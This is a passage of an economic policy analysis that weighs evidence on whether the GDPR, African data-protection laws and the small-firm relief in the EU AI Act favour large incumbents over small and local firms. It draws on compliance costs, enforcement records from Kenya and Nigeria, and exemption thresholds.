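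These explanations call for different remedies. Free templates or a subsidised data protection officer would lower a small vendor's fixed costs but would not reassure a nervous customer. A certificate that customers trust might reassure them, as might a rule that protects customers who have made reasonable checks. None of these measures would give the small vendor Google's access to data.

### What data costs small firms

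Outside the web industry, the best evidence on firm size comes from a paper by Demirer and colleagues, revised in February 2026. They used records from a large cloud-computing company to compare about 37,000 firms, each operating only in Europe or only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American ones and did 15% less computing.

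To infer the law's cost, the team first estimated how firms normally adjust their mix of storage and computing when prices change, then calculated what rise in the price of data would have produced the shift they saw in Europe after 2018. On average, the GDPR had the same effect as a 22% increase in the cost of data. The equivalent increase was 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms and about 14% for the largest fifth.

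Compliance therefore cost small firms more per unit of data, even before counting fixed costs. But data is a small part of most firms' spending, so the law raised total variable costs by an estimated 0.6% for software firms, 0.2% for services and 0.1% for manufacturers. The fixed cost of compliance is a far bigger obstacle than this increase. In the earlier example, a firm with a 20% margin needed $250,000 in sales to cover a $50,000 compliance bill. If its variable costs rise by 0.6%, its margin falls to about 19.5% and it needs about $256,000.

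Demirer and colleagues did not measure fixed costs such as the salary of a data protection officer, because their method detects only costs that change how much data a firm uses. They also left out multinationals, so they cannot compare a local firm with the foreign incumbent it competes against. Their 22% estimate depends on the assumption that, without the GDPR, European and American firms would have changed their use of computing in the same way.

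### Apps and start-ups that never appeared

None of this evidence covers firms that were never founded. Two groups of economists have looked for signs of such firms in app stores and venture capital.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In their model of how developers decide to enter and how users choose apps, the law reduces app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy.

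In a response, University of Oxford researchers (2022) argue that Google itself removed many of the apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and in 2018 it began its first large purge of outdated ones. The Play Store's app count started to fall in March 2018, nearly two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, and had lost nearly as many before. Janßen and colleagues had ruled out Google's policy changes because the dates did not match, but the Oxford researchers say they missed this change.

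The objection is strong against the claim that the GDPR removed a third of the apps in Google's store. Apple's store is not a perfect comparison, since the GDPR applied to its developers too and Apple had always removed old apps, but a law with that large an effect on one store should have had a clearer effect on the other. The objection is weaker against the fall in new apps, because purging old apps does not stop anyone from publishing new ones. Still, the Oxford response suggests that stricter review and changes to Google's search rankings may have discouraged developers. Even if Janßen and colleagues are right about entry, fewer apps does not necessarily mean fewer companies, and their paper does not report whether large developers gained the missing apps' users.

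Venture investment bears more directly on which companies get started. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared European start-ups with those in the United States and the rest of the world in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*. After the law took effect, European start-ups made fewer investment deals and raised less money. The decline was sharpest for companies that were newer, depended on data or sold to consumers. Investment had fallen much less after the EU adopted the law in 2016, so investors seem to have reacted mainly when companies had to comply. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, the drop appeared within a year of enforcement.

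This is the best evidence that the GDPR discouraged entry, but it does not isolate the effect of compliance costs. Investors might also have expected start-ups to earn less from data or to lose customers to Google. The study covers a short period and does not measure incumbents' market shares.

Campaigners against regulation have overstated the result. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) presents the 26% fall, measured relative to the United States, alongside a transatlantic investment gap of $1.21 trillion. That gap starts in 2015, three years before the law took effect. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* reports that annual venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. If the GDPR had cut European investment by 26%, reversing the loss would raise it to about 0.27% of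 GDP, closing roughly a seventh of the gap between those averages.

The newer estimates do not yet show long-run effects. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compares data-heavy industries with others, in Europe and the United States, before and after the law. In Europe's data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups. American investors also led fewer rounds. This design is better than a simple comparison of the two continents because it removes shocks that affected all European start-ups equally. However, the data end in 2019, and the main comparison by Demirer and colleagues stops in March 2020 to avoid the pandemic.

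Other researchers found little or no harm. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhuo and co-authors that found the GDPR had no effect on how internet networks connect to one another. Johnson and colleagues' 2020 draft cites Lefrere and co-authors, who found that online publishers used fewer vendors after the GDPR but did not find that publishers produced less content.

### From privacy law to AI testing

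The GDPR is a poor guide to the effects of frontier safety requirements because it covers far more firms. It applies to restaurants as well as technology companies, and a quarter of the 1,730 public fines that Demirer and colleagues collected were below €2,000. Frontier duties apply to only a handful of developers, so evidence that small firms struggled with the GDPR doesn't show whether a start-up in Nairobi would struggle with a frontier law. The GDPR is much more comparable to high-risk rules and to Kenya's bill, which would have covered even small shops.

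AI rules could also push buyers toward large vendors. Suppose a hospital in Nairobi is choosing between diagnostic software from a local company and from a large foreign competitor, and both products have passed the required tests. If the hospital would share liability for a wrong diagnosis, it may choose the foreign company because that company can afford lawyers and compensation. The more liability the law puts on the buyer, the stronger this effect would be. Exempting the local company from testing would save it money but could make the hospital even less likely to choose it, because it would have no test results to show.

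Unlike the GDPR, a testing duty does not directly restrict data, so a developer can still train its model on the same data. The duty also gives an incumbent nothing like Google's advantage in collecting consent. An AI law could create a similar advantage if it limited who may modify or share a model, since a company that makes its own models would not need anyone else's permission.

The way fines are calculated also matters. After the GDPR, websites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as websites with mostly European visitors. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a site can face a large fine even if it earns little in Europe. Only 42 of the 27,000 sites they studied blocked European visitors entirely, but Europe is a large market. A small country that used the same formula would give a foreign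 AI company a stronger reason to withdraw. Nigeria's bill reduces that risk by basing its percentage fine on revenue earned in Nigeria.

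## Data-protection law in lower-capacity countries

Kenya passed its Data Protection Act in 2019, Brazil's law took full effect in 2020 and Nigeria's followed in 2023. All three borrow heavily from the GDPR. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites critics who think European-style data laws fit badly in countries with different economies and weaker enforcement. Like the GDPR, these laws are a closer precedent for rules on ordinary AI products than for frontier safety requirements.

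### What firms must do and pay

Registration is the cheapest duty. Under Kenya's 2021 regulations, the smallest organisations pay KSh 4,000 (about $30) and large ones pay KSh 40,000 (about $300) for a certificate that lasts two years. Recording Law's *Kenya Data Privacy Laws* (2026) puts the registration threshold at KSh 5 million in annual turnover (about $38,000) or more than ten employees, though some smaller organisations must register because of the data they handle.

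Most Kenyan registrants seem to pay near the bottom of the fee scale. The regulator's accounts for the year to June 2025 record KSh 55.9 million in registration fees and 6,965 registrations, an average of about KSh 8,000 ($61) each (Kenya's Office of the Auditor-General, *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*).

Nigeria requires organisations "of major importance" to register and sorts them into three tiers, mainly by how many people's data they hold. The registration fee is ₦10,000, ₦100,000 or ₦250,000 (about $7, $70 or $175), depending on the tier. According to the law firm Templars, the top two tiers must also file an audit return every year. Mondaq's *Did you know that a DCPMI must file its data protection compliance* adds that they normally have to file it through a licensed compliance company.

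| | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Registration fee | KSh 4,000–40,000 ($30–300) | ₦10,000–250,000 ($7–175) |
| Data-protection officer | Optional | Required for organisations of major importance |
| Audits | The regulator chooses whom to audit | Yearly return from the top two tiers |
| Data leaving the country | Some data, such as school and health records, need a copy in Kenya | Firms need a legally approved basis for the transfer |
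| Organisations registered | Over 15,000 by January 2026 | 38,661 in 2025 |
| Audits or returns | 46 audits in 2024/25 | 3,327 returns in 2024–25 |

Even the highest Kenyan fee is 0.1% of revenue for a firm with $300,000 in sales. Audits and staff cost more. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the data-protection industry's cumulative revenue at ₦12 billion in 2024 and ₦25.5 billion in 2025, so the industry earned about ₦13.5 billion in 2025. Dividing that by 3,327 returns gives a rough price for the Nigerian audit of ₦4.1 million, or about $2,800, per return.

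That average is probably too high for a start-up, because it includes training, advice to firms that never filed, and work for large banks. But it leaves out the firm's own staff time. At a 20% margin, a firm would need $14,000 in sales to cover $2,800, compared with $250,000 to cover the $50,000 compliance bill in the earlier example.

A full-time data-protection officer would cost a Nigerian firm far more than the audit, but there are too few officers for most firms to have one. The Commission had verified 7,000 by 2025, enough for 18% of registered organisations if each officer worked for only one. Firms can instead hire an outside officer and share the salary with that officer's other clients.

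### How many firms comply

To calculate a compliance rate from either country's registration total, we would need to know how many organisations the law obliges to register. Dawan Africa's *Kenya's data commissioner highlights milestones at annual data privacy conference in Mombasa* reports 15,000 registrations. Most of Kenya's 7.4 million small businesses are probably below the registration threshold, but if even 1% had to register, 15,000 would be only about a fifth of the required number.

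The Kenyan totals are also inconsistent. *Kenya’s Plan to Tighten Data Protection Compliance Unveiled in ODPC’s 2025–2029 Strategy* (Gichana, 2025) gives 7,223 registrations over the regulator's first five years, whereas *Kenya strengthens data governance with new ODPC strategic plan* (Citizen Digital) gives more than 11,000 under the regulator's previous plan. Certificates expire after two years, so some counts may include renewals. The regulator missed its target of 10,000 registrations in 2024/25 and blamed applicants who did not respond to its comments.

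In Nigeria, registrations rose by 7% in 2025, but audit returns fell by 29%, from 4,691 to 3,327. Returns equalled 9% of registrations, but this figure understates compliance because the lowest tier does not have to file. Nigeria's data-protection commission gave firms 60 extra days, until 30 May 2026, to file the next round of returns, according to Onyido in *Updates on the recent activities and other developments*.

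The firms that do file are mostly ones that regulators can easily find. Finance, technology, health and insurance account for 72% of the 2,224 returns in the Commission's breakdown by sector. Finance alone accounts for 897. Commerce accounts for 72 and agriculture for 28, although both employ far more Nigerians than banks do.

Kenya's data-protection regulator had a budget of KSh 860.3 million, about $6.5 million, in 2024/25. It probably has around a hundred employees, since auditors noted that two staff members made up about 2% of its workforce. An early plan quoted by Vellum called for 222 employees. Its new five-year plan would cost KSh 12.6 billion, which averages almost three times its current budget each year, and Citizen Digital reports a funding gap of KSh 3.7 billion. The regulator also expects to lose staff because private companies want the same experts.

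### When ignoring the law is cheaper

Suppose a regulator catches a non-compliant firm with probability *q* and fines it *S*. A firm that considers only money will compare the cost of compliance, *F*, with the fine it expects, *q* × *S*, and choose the cheaper option. The entry condition then becomes

*m* × *R* ≥ *K* + min(*F*, *q* × *S*)

where min means the smaller of the two. If *q* is close to zero, the law excludes hardly anyone, however expensive compliance is.

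Under the Nigerian rules described by Mondaq, a major organisation that fails to file can face a fine of ₦10 million (about $7,000) or 2% of its annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a firm with $300,000 in revenue, the maximum is $7,000. If filing costs $2,800, filing saves the firm money only if the chance of that fine is above 40%. Vanguard reports 11 significant enforcement actions to date, compared with 38,677 registered organisations. Even if each action had led to the $7,000 fine, the average would be about $2 per organisation. The Commission describes its approach as "restorative rather than punitive" and prefers warnings and negotiated fees.

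Kenya's regulator collected KSh 754,454 in fines in 2024/25, about $5,700. It earned 74 times as much from registration fees. Its report puts the year's penalty notices at seven in one place and twenty in another. Even twenty would be one for every 750 registered organisations. Between the Data Protection Act's passage and January 2026, the regulator also issued 184 orders to compensate people affected by data breaches, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: ODPC Issues 184 Compensation Orders to Data Protection Complainants* (2026).

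Kenya's audit record provides the most direct official evidence that some firms cannot afford to comply. The regulator planned 20 private-sector audits but completed 15, because some firms could not afford the accredited auditors. It does not report that any of these firms closed, so the immediate effect was that they went unaudited.

Organisations can also avoid the cost of complying by producing cheap paperwork. The Nigerian regulator finds that they often copy and paste privacy notices that do not match what they do with data. It also calls the privacy notice the first and easiest way to spot an organisation that is breaking the law. Checking notices first makes sense for an overstretched regulator, but it draws attention to firms with a website and a published notice. A lender that works through an unregistered app or a messaging group leaves less to inspect.

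Weak enforcement can therefore still hurt some local firms. Take the case of two hypothetical lenders in Lagos, each with $100,000 in sales and $20,000 left after variable costs. One needs a partner bank, which insists on an audit return, so that lender pays $2,800, or 14% of its $20,000. Its informal rival pays nothing and can charge borrowers less. The law disadvantages the formal lender, but the first to benefit is another local firm. A foreign lender gains only if borrowers who leave the formal lender choose it over the informal one.

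People harmed by the informal lender's software have little protection. Nigerian law gives borrowers a right to human review of important automated decisions, but the Commission reports that many organisations skip this review, especially in credit scoring. The Commission suspects that many people have been refused benefits without learning why.

### Fines on local and foreign firms

Kenya's best-known penalties fell mainly on local businesses. In September 2023 the regulator fined Roma School KSh 4.55 million (about $35,000) for posting pupils' pictures without their parents' consent. It fined Mulla Pride, which ran two lending apps, KSh 2.975 million (about $23,000) for sending threatening messages to people whose contact details it had obtained from others. It also fined Casa Vera, a Nairobi nightclub, KSh 1.85 million (about $14,000) for using a customer's picture. Earlier, the regulator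 had fined the Kenyan arm of the Chinese phone maker Oppo KSh 5 million, the maximum.

A fine the size of Mulla Pride's would be 7.5% of annual revenue for a lender with $300,000 in sales. But these firms were fined for misconduct rather than paperwork failures. They could have avoided the fines at almost no cost by asking for consent or not sending threats, so the cases are weak evidence on whether fixed compliance costs exclude honest firms.

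Foreign companies can be harder to discipline. Kenya's regulator listed the reluctance of "data superpowers (e.g., Facebook)" to follow data-protection rules among the issues affecting its strategy.

Nigeria's competition and consumer agency fined Meta, Facebook's owner, $220 million in July 2024, partly over WhatsApp's privacy policy, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission imposed a separate $32.8 million penalty in February 2025 for advertising based on people's behaviour without their consent. Meta challenged that penalty in court and later settled with the commission.

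The Commission has collected far less than the headline figures, which make Nigeria look much tougher on foreign companies than on local ones. Vanguard puts the Commission's total income from registrations, compliance payments and fines at ₦7.2 billion, about $5 million. That is less than a sixth of the $32.8 million penalty against Meta, so the company cannot have paid the original sum in full into those funds. The competition agency's separate $220 million fine equals about 0.13% of Meta's worldwide revenue for 2024, a much smaller share of revenue than a Kenyan lender might pay.

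These cases show that some regulators in poorer countries can punish foreign firms as well as their own. They are not a full count of penalties by ownership, and the Kenyan and Nigerian totals do not separate local firms from foreign ones. Nigeria also has more than 160 million internet users, which gives Meta good reason to stay in the market, and most low-capacity jurisdictions lack that advantage.

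### Who gained from Brazil's copy of the GDPR

Data-protection laws create demand for compliance tools, such as software for encrypting data, removing names or tracking consent. According to *The effects on local innovation arising from replicating the GDPR* (Gadoni Canaan, 2023), copying the GDPR into Brazilian law created a market for these tools, but mainly foreign firms benefited.

The argument is that the Brazilian law leaves firms needing new tools, which American and European vendors are better placed to supply. The law sets goals without prescribing a technology and, like the GDPR, requires firms to consider the current state of technology when they design products. The vendors' advantage comes from having more venture capital, easier access to research and more patents. OneTrust, the American market leader, had raised over $510 million and held more than 200 patents.

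Before Brazil's data-protection law, a trade association's survey found no privacy-technology vendors in the country. By 2021, Gadoni Canaan counted 17 Western vendors and four Brazilian ones.

This evidence shows which companies supplied a new market, but not whether any lost business in an existing one. The four Brazilian companies may owe their business to the law. Foreign companies already held more than 70% of Brazil's software market, so their lead in privacy tools could reflect an advantage they had before Brazil adopted the law. The study compares legal texts and uses market reports, but it does not estimate what would have happened under a different law or examine the bakeries, banks and app developers that had to buy the tools.

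Gadoni Canaan wants Brazil to require firms to buy some of their privacy technology from domestic suppliers, and acknowledges that too high a quota could raise prices. The requirement would guarantee local vendors a market, but local AI start-ups that had to buy from them might face a higher *F*.

Nigeria has created a similar market through licensing. It had 306 licensed compliance companies in 2025, up from 138 in 2022, and the Commission credits the data-protection industry with 41,425 jobs. Even if all the money stays in Nigeria, the firms that pay for the audits bear the cost of these jobs. Compliance companies also have an interest in keeping the audit requirement, much as Stigler's theory would predict.

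### Privacy rules and AI testing in Kenya

In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the Partnership on AI, Talita Dias describes a case in which data-protection law made AI testing more expensive. The Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence (AICE) Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, wanted to assess the safety of AI systems using data from several countries. Kenyan law restricted its use of personal data, and neighbouring countries' localisation rules required data to stay within their borders.

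AICE combined federated learning with blockchain cryptography. Normally, researchers copy everyone's data to one server and train or test a model there. With federated learning, they send the model to each place where data are stored and get back only the results, such as changes to the model's parameters. Dias writes that both techniques are difficult and costly, and that removing identifying details from the data could have protected people equally well for a fraction of the price.

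Dias's account is plausible, but it covers only one organisation's experience and includes no budget for comparing the two methods. Laws modelled on the GDPR generally do not cover data that nobody can link to a person. The obstacle may therefore have been the difficulty of proving that the data were anonymous, or a localisation rule that covered even anonymous data. A regulator could make anonymity easier to prove by publishing a standard for anonymisation, but it could not change a neighbouring country's localisation rule.

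The costs are a particular problem for local developers because they need local data to find where their models fail local users. A company that tests its model in California on English text never has to move a Kenyan patient's records across a border. It also avoids the expense of testing the model on Kenyan patients, but then it won't find out whether the model works badly for them. A law that required local testing would remove that advantage, but it would impose AICE's problem on everyone who tried to comply.

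Dias based the brief partly on interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Asia and Latin America. One said that in poorer countries, mainly companies with international clients test their AI, and that they do so because of rules such as the EU's AI Act. Foreign buyers may therefore enforce testing more effectively than a local regulator with a hundred employees.

### A test using the thresholds

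Regulators have counted registrations, returns, fees and fines. Claims that small firms cannot afford compliance rest on testimony from AICE, Kenya's regulator and people such as the contributor to KICTANet's *ODPC Draft Strategic Plan for the next five years* (2025) who asked for a cheaper process for small businesses. Neither the counts nor the testimony shows how many firms the laws kept out of the market.

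Researchers could use Kenya's ten-employee threshold to test whether data-protection registration leads small firms to close or stop hiring. They could follow firms with nine to twelve employees from before registration began in 2022 until several years afterwards, excluding lenders, clinics and others that must register at any size. If firms just above the threshold became more likely to close than those just below it, or if many firms stopped hiring at ten, the law would be the likely reason. The KSh 5 million turnover threshold would be harder to use because Kenyan firms also have to register for value-added tax at that level.

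A similar study in Nigeria could compare firms on either side of the line between the lowest tier and the next, above which firms must file a yearly audit return. The Commission already knows which firms registered and filed, and company records would show which survived. To test for entrenchment, researchers would also need to ask closed firms' customers whether they had moved to a foreign company, a local competitor or an informal one.

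## Exemptions and lighter duties for small firms

Kenya's ten-employee registration threshold and Nigeria's audit tiers spare small organisations some duties under data-protection law. Some governments have included similar relief in AI law, and supporters of safety rules cite it in response to the claim that such rules entrench incumbents. How well it answers that claim depends on the kind of relief.

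### How relief changes the entry condition

A firm enters if its margin (*m*) times its expected revenue (*R*) covers its compliance costs (*F*) plus its other fixed costs (*K*). Suppose the margin is 20% and *F* is a one-time $50,000, including $12,500 for paperwork and $10,000 for an outside certifier.

| Relief | Effect | Fall in break-even sales |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption below a size line | *F* is zero until the firm crosses the line | $250,000 |
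| Simpler paperwork | Halves the $12,500 | $31,250 |
| Lower fees | Halves the $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Lower fines | Reduces the penalty for breaking the law, not *F* | None for a firm that complies |
| Deadline 16 months later | The firm pays the same *F* later | $54,000, if its investors expect 20% a year |

A full exemption saves small firms the most money, but they lose it if they grow past the threshold. Suppose a law exempts firms with annual sales below $1 million and costs larger ones $50,000 a year. A firm just under the threshold that keeps 20% of its sales after variable costs has $200,000 left. Once over the threshold, it needs $1.25 million in sales to keep as much. The gap is always *F*/*m*, the annual compliance cost divided by the share of sales left after variable costs. A firm that could reach only $1.1 million would earn more by turning customers away to stay exempt.

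An exemption for small firms could let many local firms enter the market while giving each a reason to stay below the size limit. If firms below that limit are too small to affect the foreign incumbent's prices, they pose little threat to it.

### What the EU adopted in 2026

The EU's AI Act does not exempt small firms from its high-risk duties. According to *AI Act* (2025), a check by Ireland's Department of Enterprise of the law's effect on small firms, the European Commission's reason is that software scales so easily that a small company can affect millions of people, and exempting it would undermine public trust in AI. The Irish document accepts that a small firm with a high-risk system would bear costs similar to a large company's, yet it answers "no" to the form's question about whether small firms are likely to feel a greater impact than others. That answer is hard to defend, since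 equal costs are a greater burden on a small firm.

The Act offers small firms lighter ways to comply instead of an exemption. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended these options and took effect on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties were due to start. It covers SMEs and small mid-caps, a new category in the Act. SMEs have fewer than 250 staff and either up to €50 million in turnover or up to €43 million in assets. Small mid-caps have fewer than 750 staff and either up to €150 million in turnover or up to €129 million in assets.

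| Relief for high-risk systems | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Short form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes, new in 2026 |
| Simplified quality management | Yes, if independent of other companies; before 2026, only firms with under ten staff | No, but the system must be proportionate to the firm's size |
| Lower conformity assessment fees | Yes | No |
| Lower maximum fines | Yes | Yes, new in 2026, except for banned uses of AI |

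Certifiers have to accept the short form, but it may save less than its name suggests. It must still cover every item in the Act's list of technical documentation, and paperwork makes up only about a quarter of the 2021 cost estimate for one high-risk system.

Simplified quality management could save much more. Quality management accounts for €42,000 to €60,000 of the €55,000 to €73,000 that the credit-scoring start-up in Nairobi would pay in its first year. If simplification halved that cost, the total would fall to between €34,000 and €43,000, and break-even sales would fall from €275,000–365,000 to €170,000–215,000. The actual saving is still unknown because it depends on guidelines that the Commission has yet to write.

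According to the European Commission's *Article 62* page, certifiers must reduce their fees for SMEs in proportion to each firm's size and market. The credit-scoring start-up gains nothing, because it may assess its own product. A small maker of diagnostic devices, which usually needs an outside certifier, could save thousands of euros.

#### Lower fines

For most breaches, a large company risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME, and now for a small mid-cap, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A firm with €300,000 in sales therefore risks at most €9,000 instead of €15 million.

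This protects a founder from ruin over an honest mistake, but it also weakens the incentive to comply. Meeting the Act's five basic requirements costs about €29,000 a year by the 2021 estimate, so even if a fine were certain, it would cost this firm less than a year of compliance. The maximum fine exceeds €29,000 only once sales pass about €976,000. Regulators can also order a product off the market, which puts all of the firm's revenue at risk, so the incentive to comply has to come mostly from that threat.

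#### Later deadlines

The Omnibus postponed the duties for credit scoring, recruitment and other listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Both delays apply to companies of every size. The EU said it postponed the duties because technical standards and national regulators were not ready, which had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Waiting for standards can reduce *F* itself, since a firm that complies before they exist may have to redo the work.

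The delay also favors companies that are already selling. A high-risk system that reaches the EU market before the new date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, and selling one unit in time protects later copies of the same model. A lender's software launched in November 2027 could still be sold in 2029 without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that launched in January 2028 would have to pay for one. Large companies have more products ready to launch, but a local start-up that moves quickly gains the same protection. The protection will seldom last long, because developers update AI products often. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

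ACT, a trade group for app developers, had called the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies and credits the Omnibus with addressing several of its concerns. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly bought time. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) likewise warns that the underlying obligations remain and take a long time to prepare for. Raposo is right about the deadlines, but she may be too harsh on quality management, where the savings could be large if the guidelines are generous.

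Developers of general-purpose models get much less relief. The short form, the simplified quality management and the lower fines all apply to AI systems, not to models. A university laboratory that publishes a Swahili model in Europe has the same documentation duties as before.

### Korea, India and Brazil

South Korea's AI Framework Act does not exempt small firms from its duties either. It directs the government to favour them in its support programmes and allows it to help them with safety certification and impact assessments. Such support lowers *F* without leaving the public unprotected, but it requires a budget and staff, which low-capacity jurisdictions lack by definition.

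India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the central government exempt chosen groups of firms, including start-ups, from duties such as telling people what data a company collects, keeping that data accurate and deleting it when it is no longer needed. Exempt firms must still secure the data and report breaches. Only a company incorporated in India can count as a start-up, so this relief favours local developers over foreign incumbents more directly than the EU's does. But a founder cannot rely on it until the government issues a notice, and a later government can withdraw it. Start-ups were in a similar position in March 2024, when a minister used a social media post to exempt them from the AI permission rule.

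Brazil's data-protection authority considers both size and risk when it lightens firms' duties. Its 2022 regulation lets small businesses and start-ups keep simplified records, do without a data-protection officer and take twice as long to answer requests, unless their processing is high-risk. To count as high-risk, the processing must be large in scale or able to affect people's basic interests significantly, and it must also involve something like sensitive data, surveillance of public places or fully automated decisions, including credit profiling. A ten-person company whose software rejects loan applicants across Brazil therefore does not qualify for the lighter duties.

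### What happens at a size line

The best-known evidence on how firms behave near a size threshold comes from France, where many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and share profits. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, 2016) examined French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that far more reported 49 employees than 50. Using a model in which better managers run larger firms, the paper estimated that the laws would have to be as burdensome as a 2.3% tax on labour to produce this pile-up below 50.

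They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost most and large firms also lost, while small firms gained because they faced weaker competition for staff and customers. In France, the size threshold held back large firms more than it protected them. The incentive to stop at 49 employees carries over to AI rules, but the size of the loss does not, since labour laws cost more with each worker and a conformity assessment mostly does not. Some of the pile-up below the threshold may also be false reporting. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu later found signs that French firms near the threshold understate their headcounts, which lets them escape the law while still growing.

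American accounting rules are closer to AI documentation. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and auditors to check the assessment. Companies with less than $75 million in publicly traded shares could start complying later. Peter Iliev used this cutoff in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) to compare similar companies that did and did not have to comply. Compliance made reported earnings more cautious, but it raised costs and on balance reduced the market value of small companies.

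That is strong evidence that fixed paperwork can cost a small firm more than its owners gain. It would be weaker evidence against an AI rule. Section 404 exists to protect shareholders, so a share price reflects both its costs and most of its benefits. An AI rule may protect people other than shareholders. If a rule required a lender to test its model, for example, the lender's share price would not reflect the benefit to rejected borrowers.

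Regulators postponed the auditor's check for small companies several times, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them. Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman reported in 2009 that, during the postponements, exempt companies invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders than comparable firms, which suggests that some were trying to stay small enough to remain exempt. A firm that prepares early for the EU's 2027 deadline risks spending money on compliance that its slower competitors will never have to spend.

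#### The GDPR exemption that helped few firms

The GDPR exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of how they process personal data, unless the processing is likely to pose a risk, involves sensitive data or is "not occasional". Almost every company in Europe falls below that threshold, but the exemption has relieved few of them, because any firm with a payroll or a regular customer list processes data more than occasionally.

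The EU is changing this rule in a separate package, Omnibus IV. Taylor Wessing's *Omnibus IV simplification package* reports that the Commission worried about a "cliff edge": firms lose their relief abruptly when they outgrow SME status, which might discourage growth. The Commission proposed extending the relief to firms with up to 750 staff. Negotiators then raised the limit to 1,000 staff and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026). The European Parliament adopted the change in November 2026, keeping the duties for high-risk activities, according to Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026). The Council must also formally approve the agreement.

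The new exception matters more than the higher limit, although the limit has drawn most of the attention. The mid-cap category as first proposed covered only about 38,000 EU companies, while the GDPR applies to more than 20 million firms, nearly all of them below the old limit. Restricting the duty to high-risk activities could give those smaller firms the relief that the original exemption seemed to offer.

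*Omnibus IV*, from AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, warned that the Commission's proposals would cause a "massive erosion of data protection". The warning is more convincing for mid-caps than for corner shops, because a company with 900 employees can spare someone to keep a register, and without a register it may not know what data it holds when a customer asks.

### Papers that customers still want

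Even if a law exempts small firms from producing a document, their customers can still require it. The lender in Lagos pays for an audit return because its partner bank insists on it, and European websites dropped small vendors that may have broken no rule. If buyers demand the full file, an exempt firm still incurs *F*. The EU's certifiers must accept the short documentation form, but a hospital or bank choosing a supplier does not have to.

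The Omnibus adds to this pressure by requiring the maker of a high-risk system and any company that supplies its model, tools or components to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide. A breach can bring a fine. The rule gives a start-up a legal claim to information that it would struggle to get from a large model supplier by bargaining. But it also applies when the start-up is the supplier, with no exemption for size.

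The rule exempts suppliers that publish components under an open licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A start-up that built a lending product on one of Meta's open-weight models and sold it in Europe would therefore seem to need a written agreement with Meta, which has little reason to negotiate with it. It is unclear whether Meta's standard licence would be enough.

### Large firms that restructure

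Relief for small firms also gives large firms a reason to try to qualify as small. The simplest method would be for a company like Google to move a product into a ten-person subsidiary. The EU's definition of an SME prevents this, because a company must count the staff and sales of every business that it controls or that controls it.

The Omnibus is stricter still about simplified quality management, which it denies to any SME with a "linked" or "partner" enterprise. That usually means another company that owns at least a quarter of the SME. Minority stakes held by venture capital funds generally don't count. But if the start-up in Nairobi sold 30% of its shares to a telecoms company, it would lose the most valuable relief in the package, even if it still had ten employees and no new revenue.

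Exemptions that depend on the type of activity are easier to exploit. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) list ways companies could obey the wording of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. A developer could avoid the high-risk rules for education by marketing a tutoring system as a general-purpose model that schools happen to use. It could label commercial work as research, or claim the open-source exemption for a model that costs too much for most rivals to run. The paper compares these tactics to Chrysler designing a small passenger vehicle so that American regulators would class it as a light truck. Most of the tactics are predictions, since the Act is too new for many documented cases.

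If the predictions are right, large companies will benefit most, because restructuring is itself a fixed cost. Suppose lawyers and engineers charge $400,000 to redesign a company's products so that they fall outside a rule costing $50,000 per product. A company with twenty products would save $600,000 by redesigning them, while a start-up with one product would lose $350,000 and so would comply instead.

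### Relief by size or by risk

Under the EU's definition, nearly every Kenyan business would count as an SME. Average income per person is roughly twenty times higher in the EU than in Kenya, so the EU's turnover limit of €50 million, scaled to Kenyan incomes, would be about €2.5 million. The headcount limit is just as generous, since a digital lender with 60 employees can serve a million borrowers.

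Europe's broad definition of an SME does limited harm there because SMEs still have to meet the high-risk requirements. If another legislature fully exempted every firm within the European size limit, local developers would avoid compliance costs, but the people their products affect would lose most of their protection. The law would cover banks, telecoms companies and multinationals but exempt the small lenders whose borrowers have the fewest ways to complain.

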